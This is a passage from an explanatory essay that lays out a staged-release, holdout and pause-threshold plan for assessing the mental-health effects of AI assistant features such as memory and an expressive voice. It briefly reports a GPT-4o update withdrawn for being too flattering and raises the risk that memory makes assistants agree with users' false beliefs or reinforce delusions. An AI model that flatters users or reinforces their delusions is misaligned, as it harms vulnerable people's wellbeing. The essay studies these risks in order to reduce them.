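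OpenAI has already tried two of the other measures. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which moves users predicted to be under 18 into a restricted version with quiet hours and alerts to parents, according to SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026). The alerts failed in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, so the team asks the company to test its own alerts before launch. In May 2026 OpenAI began introducing the second measure, Trusted Contact. It lets an adult name one person whom OpenAI may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026).

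The company then replies to each recommendation, and publishes its replies before the launch:

| Recommendation | Decision | Reason given | Who and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep memory and the expressive voice off for under-18s | Accepted | Trials have studied only adults | Head of youth products, before stage 1 |
| Leave memory off until adults turn it on | Refused | Few people would find the setting, and those with long-term illness would lose the benefit. The app will ask every user on first use instead | Head of product, before stage 1 |
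| Ask before storing health details | Accepted | Cheap, and users expect it | Privacy lead, before stage 1 |
| Never store delusional beliefs | Partly accepted | Software cannot reliably recognise them. The assistant will record such statements as the user's view | Safety lead, before stage 2 |
| Offer a trusted contact for crises | Accepted | Other companies have shown it is feasible | Safety lead, before stage 3 |
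| Hold back a comparison group for a year | Partly accepted | Rivals offer both features, so the group will wait six months | Head of research, from stage 4 |

The refusal in the second row may be reasonable, and an outsider can now check whether it is by finding out how many users said yes when asked. An empty "reason" column would be an early sign that the assessment was being treated as a formality.

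### How many people each stage needs

In a staged release, the company can make each group just large enough to reveal the next-rarest harm. The rule of three is not enough here, because psychosis and suicide also occur without the features, so the team has to compare users who have them with users who do not. If a share p of people would be harmed during the stage anyway, the number needed to detect a doubling is roughly:

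people in each group ≈ 24 / p

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 50% increase would take more than three times as many people.

| Stage | People given the features | People held back | What the stage should detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Employees and paid volunteers | 2,000 | None | Broken safeguards, such as an alert that never arrives |
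| 2. First users | 24,000 | 24,000 | A doubling of a harm that affects 1 in 1,000, such as a psychiatric hospital stay |
| 3. Wider group | 240,000 | 240,000 | A doubling of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000, such as a psychotic episode |
| 4. Large group | 2.4 million | 2.4 million | A doubling of a harm that affects 1 in 100,000, such as suicide |
| 5. General release | Everyone else | The same 2.4 million, for six months | Slower changes, such as depression and loneliness |

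The rates are illustrative, and a real team would take them from health statistics for the length of each stage. Even in stage 4, only 0.6% of the assistant's users would have the new features.

Vaccine developers learned from experience to make trials large enough to detect rare harms. The United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, in 1998 after trials in about 10,000 infants. Doctors then reported a dangerous bowel blockage, which the vaccine caused in roughly 1 in 10,000 infants, and the manufacturer withdrew it the next year. The makers of two later rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants to look for the same problem.

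Software companies release in stages too, but usually to catch faults that appear quickly. Apple's App Store lets developers send an automatic update to 1% of users on the first day and to everyone by the seventh, and pause if something breaks. OpenAI expected to finish introducing ChatGPT for Teens in about two weeks. Either schedule is long enough to reveal a crash but too short to show much about depression. If stages 2 to 4 each lasted eight weeks, together they would take almost six months. The company could save time by starting one stage while still following people from the previous one.

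Measuring the harm is harder than recruiting people. The company cannot see hospital stays, so it would need volunteers to answer surveys or share health records. If only 16% replied, as in the emulated trial of AI use and depression, stage 3 would need about 1.5 million people in each group.

Counting worrying messages would be easier but could mislead. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, the amount of personal information people shared rose faster when the model had memory. If memory also makes suicidal users more open, the company would see more messages about suicide even without an increase in the number of suicidal users.

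### Why some users should wait

A company that only compared its users before and after the launch could easily misjudge the launch's effect. In the same five-day trial, people felt closer to the model after every session. If all of them had used the memory model, the researchers might have attributed this to memory, but closeness rose just as fast in the group without it. Over several months, exams, holidays, a recession or an unrelated update could also change people's moods.

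Random selection deals with most of this, because the two groups live through the same events. It also matters for benefits. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* reports that depression scores fell by 2.7 points among people using an AI therapy app and by 2.5 among people using ChatGPT. Both falls were smaller than the 3.3 points clinicians usually consider meaningful. Comparing the two groups cannot show how many people would have improved with neither product.

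Comparing users who have the new features with the held-back users measures only what those features add, since the held-back users still have the old assistant. To study the assistant as a whole, researchers also need data on people who do not use it, whom company data leave out. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. The team would therefore pay for a separate survey of the general population. For teenagers, it might randomly choose towns instead of individuals, because one teenager's use can affect their friends.

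Some people will object to being part of an experiment. Companies already test features on random groups of users, usually without telling them, but a study of depression or suicide needs consent and an ethics review. Making one group wait for the features is fair as long as nobody knows whether they do more good than harm.

### When to pause

Executives who decide what counts as a problem after seeing the results will be tempted to explain a bad one away. The team therefore sets its thresholds before the launch. In stage 3, it would expect about 24 psychotic episodes in each group of 240,000 if the features are harmless. Chance will make the numbers differ, so it has to choose how large a gap should trigger a pause:

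| Pause if the group with the features has at least | Chance of pausing if the features are harmless | Chance of pausing if they double the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 more episodes | 26% | 99% |
| 10 more episodes | 9% | 96% |
| 17 more episodes | 1% | 81% |

The team chooses a threshold of 10 because an unnecessary pause would last a few weeks, while a missed doubling would cause about 40,000 extra episodes if the features reached all 400 million users. A scientist testing a theory might choose 17 to avoid announcing an effect that isn't real. The percentages assume a single check at the end of the stage. Weekly checks would cause more false alarms unless the team raised the threshold for the early ones, as the committees that monitor drug trials do.

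Other triggers don't require statistics. One failed crisis alert should stop the release until the company has fixed the fault. A death in which the assistant appears to have encouraged suicide should start a review within a day. Drug regulators also act on a small number of cases when an event is unusual enough. In April 2021, US authorities recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six reports of a rare clotting disorder among more than 6.8 million doses. They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning.

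Users' ratings would make a poor threshold. In the four-week trial, people at first rated warm models 11 points more engaging than cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering, even though small-scale user tests had looked good.

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google staff, proposes something similar for health products. It recommends that clinicians and developers agree on passing thresholds for each phase, based on each product's risk. It also suggests silent trials, in which a new version runs in the background and users never see its replies. The company could use one before stage 1 to check whether memory makes the assistant more likely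 to agree with false beliefs.

Pausing can also harm users. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when a companion's personality changes. The team therefore distinguishes between freezing the release and switching the features off. Freezing the release stops new users from getting the features and harms nobody who already has them. Switching the features off is a stronger step, and the company should warn people first unless the danger is immediate.

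### Releases every two weeks

Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). That is about one every 12 days, too often for each to get a six-month assessment.

The company could instead assess the whole assistant in full once a year and give each change a short review of two or three days. The reviewers would rerun a fixed set of tests and ask whether the change affects:

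- who can use the assistant
- how long people are likely to spend with it
- what it remembers
- how it sounds or expresses emotion
- whether the company can switch the change off.

A coding improvement would normally pass. Memory and the expressive voice would each fail, so the team would reassess the pathways they affect. Regulators similarly let seasonal flu vaccine manufacturers update the strains each year without repeating the large original trials. Nobody appears to have tried this approach for the health effects of chatbots.

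Small changes can add up across releases. If each of five releases made the assistant reinforce 3% more delusions than the one before, reviewers might call each change trivial, but the total increase would be 16%. Reviewers should therefore compare each version with the last one that had a full assessment, as well as with its predecessor.

### Uses nobody planned

Even a careful team will miss some uses. In the survey Kirk and colleagues ran before their trial, a third of participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. Most of them had used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, and few had used companionship apps.

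Monitoring is better than prediction at finding such uses. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, published in September 2025, shows that a developer can study usage on a large scale, and found that most conversations concerned everyday tasks. If the hypothetical company's monthly sample showed that families were leaving relatives with dementia to talk to the expressive voice for hours, a use no one had included in the scope, the team could screen it as a new proposal. They might find that it gives carers some relief but also creates a risk that nobody notices a fall.

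The company should not wait for complaints, because a person with dementia is unlikely to make one. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also consider complaints and serious incidents insufficient on their own. Drug regulators supplement company data with reports from doctors and patients, as in Britain's Yellow Card scheme. A similar scheme for AI would let a psychiatrist report several patients with the same delusion, though these reports could not show how common the delusion was.

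But monitoring detects a harm only after it has happened to someone, so prediction is still necessary for harms that are severe or irreversible, and for those that people can foresee, such as harm to a teenager who confides at night in an AI with a warm voice.

### Open weights

If the company published the model's weights, most of this plan would stop working. The company could not withhold the model from a comparison group, pause the release at a threshold, recall copies or enforce age limits. Kirk and colleagues used an open-weight model, Llama 3.1, and made it much warmer or colder without retraining it. Their work helps researchers, but the developer of a companion app could use the same method to make users as attached to a model as possible.

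The team would have to settle more before a model's weights are published. It could require the company to run the model on its own servers through all five stages, then publish the version that passed. It could also test the model after other people modify it or add their own memory software, which is often separate from the weights. *Recalling Too Well* tested five models and three memory systems, which shows that such tests are practical. For severe harms, the team should demand stronger evidence than it would for a hosted product, because it will not get a second chance to act.

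### Who should carry out the assessment

| Assessor | Access to data | Expertise | Independence | Power to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full access to logs, settings and experiments | Knows the product, often lacks public health staff | Weak, since it profits from the launch | Complete |
| Independent body | What the developer shares or the law requires | Can hire epidemiologists, has to learn the product | Strong if the developer neither chooses nor pays it | None of its own |
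| Regulator | Can demand data if the law allows | Often limited, and has to compete for staff | Independent of the company, but open to political pressure | Strong if a release needs approval |

Developers have shared some data with outsiders. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes the company's work with the MIT Media Lab, which included the trial by Fang and colleagues. According to Perlis and colleagues, a related report covered more than 3 million conversations. This work shows that research on usage data is feasible, but OpenAI's staff were among the researchers, so it is weaker evidence that a company would give a critic the same access.

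OpenAI also offered $5 million in grants for outside research on teenagers and AI. SmarterArticles reports that applicants would be judged partly on whether they could produce trustworthy findings, favourable or not. But OpenAI chooses the winners. Applications also opened three weeks after ChatGPT for Teens began to reach users, so the research could inform later versions but not the original launch.

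Outsiders can do some of the work without a developer's help. The study of 187,093 ChatGPT conversations used its participants' own chat histories, and Kirk and several colleagues worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) presents an interview-based audit that researchers, charities and public bodies can use on AI projects. The audit is meant for systems already in use, so it suits monitoring after release better than deciding whether to launch.

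No single assessor has everything the job needs, so the best arrangement is probably for an independent body to write the assessment and set the thresholds, the developer to run the stages and supply the data, and a regulator to enforce a pause. A levy on all large developers could pay for the independent body, so that no company could choose a lenient assessor. This arrangement would probably need new legislation, because existing laws mostly give regulators powers over catastrophic risks.

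Until then, a developer could borrow from drug trials, in which an independent committee sees the results as they arrive and advises the sponsor whether to stop. The developer could publish the committee's thresholds before stage 1 and promise to freeze the release if the results cross one, a promise it could still break, but only publicly.
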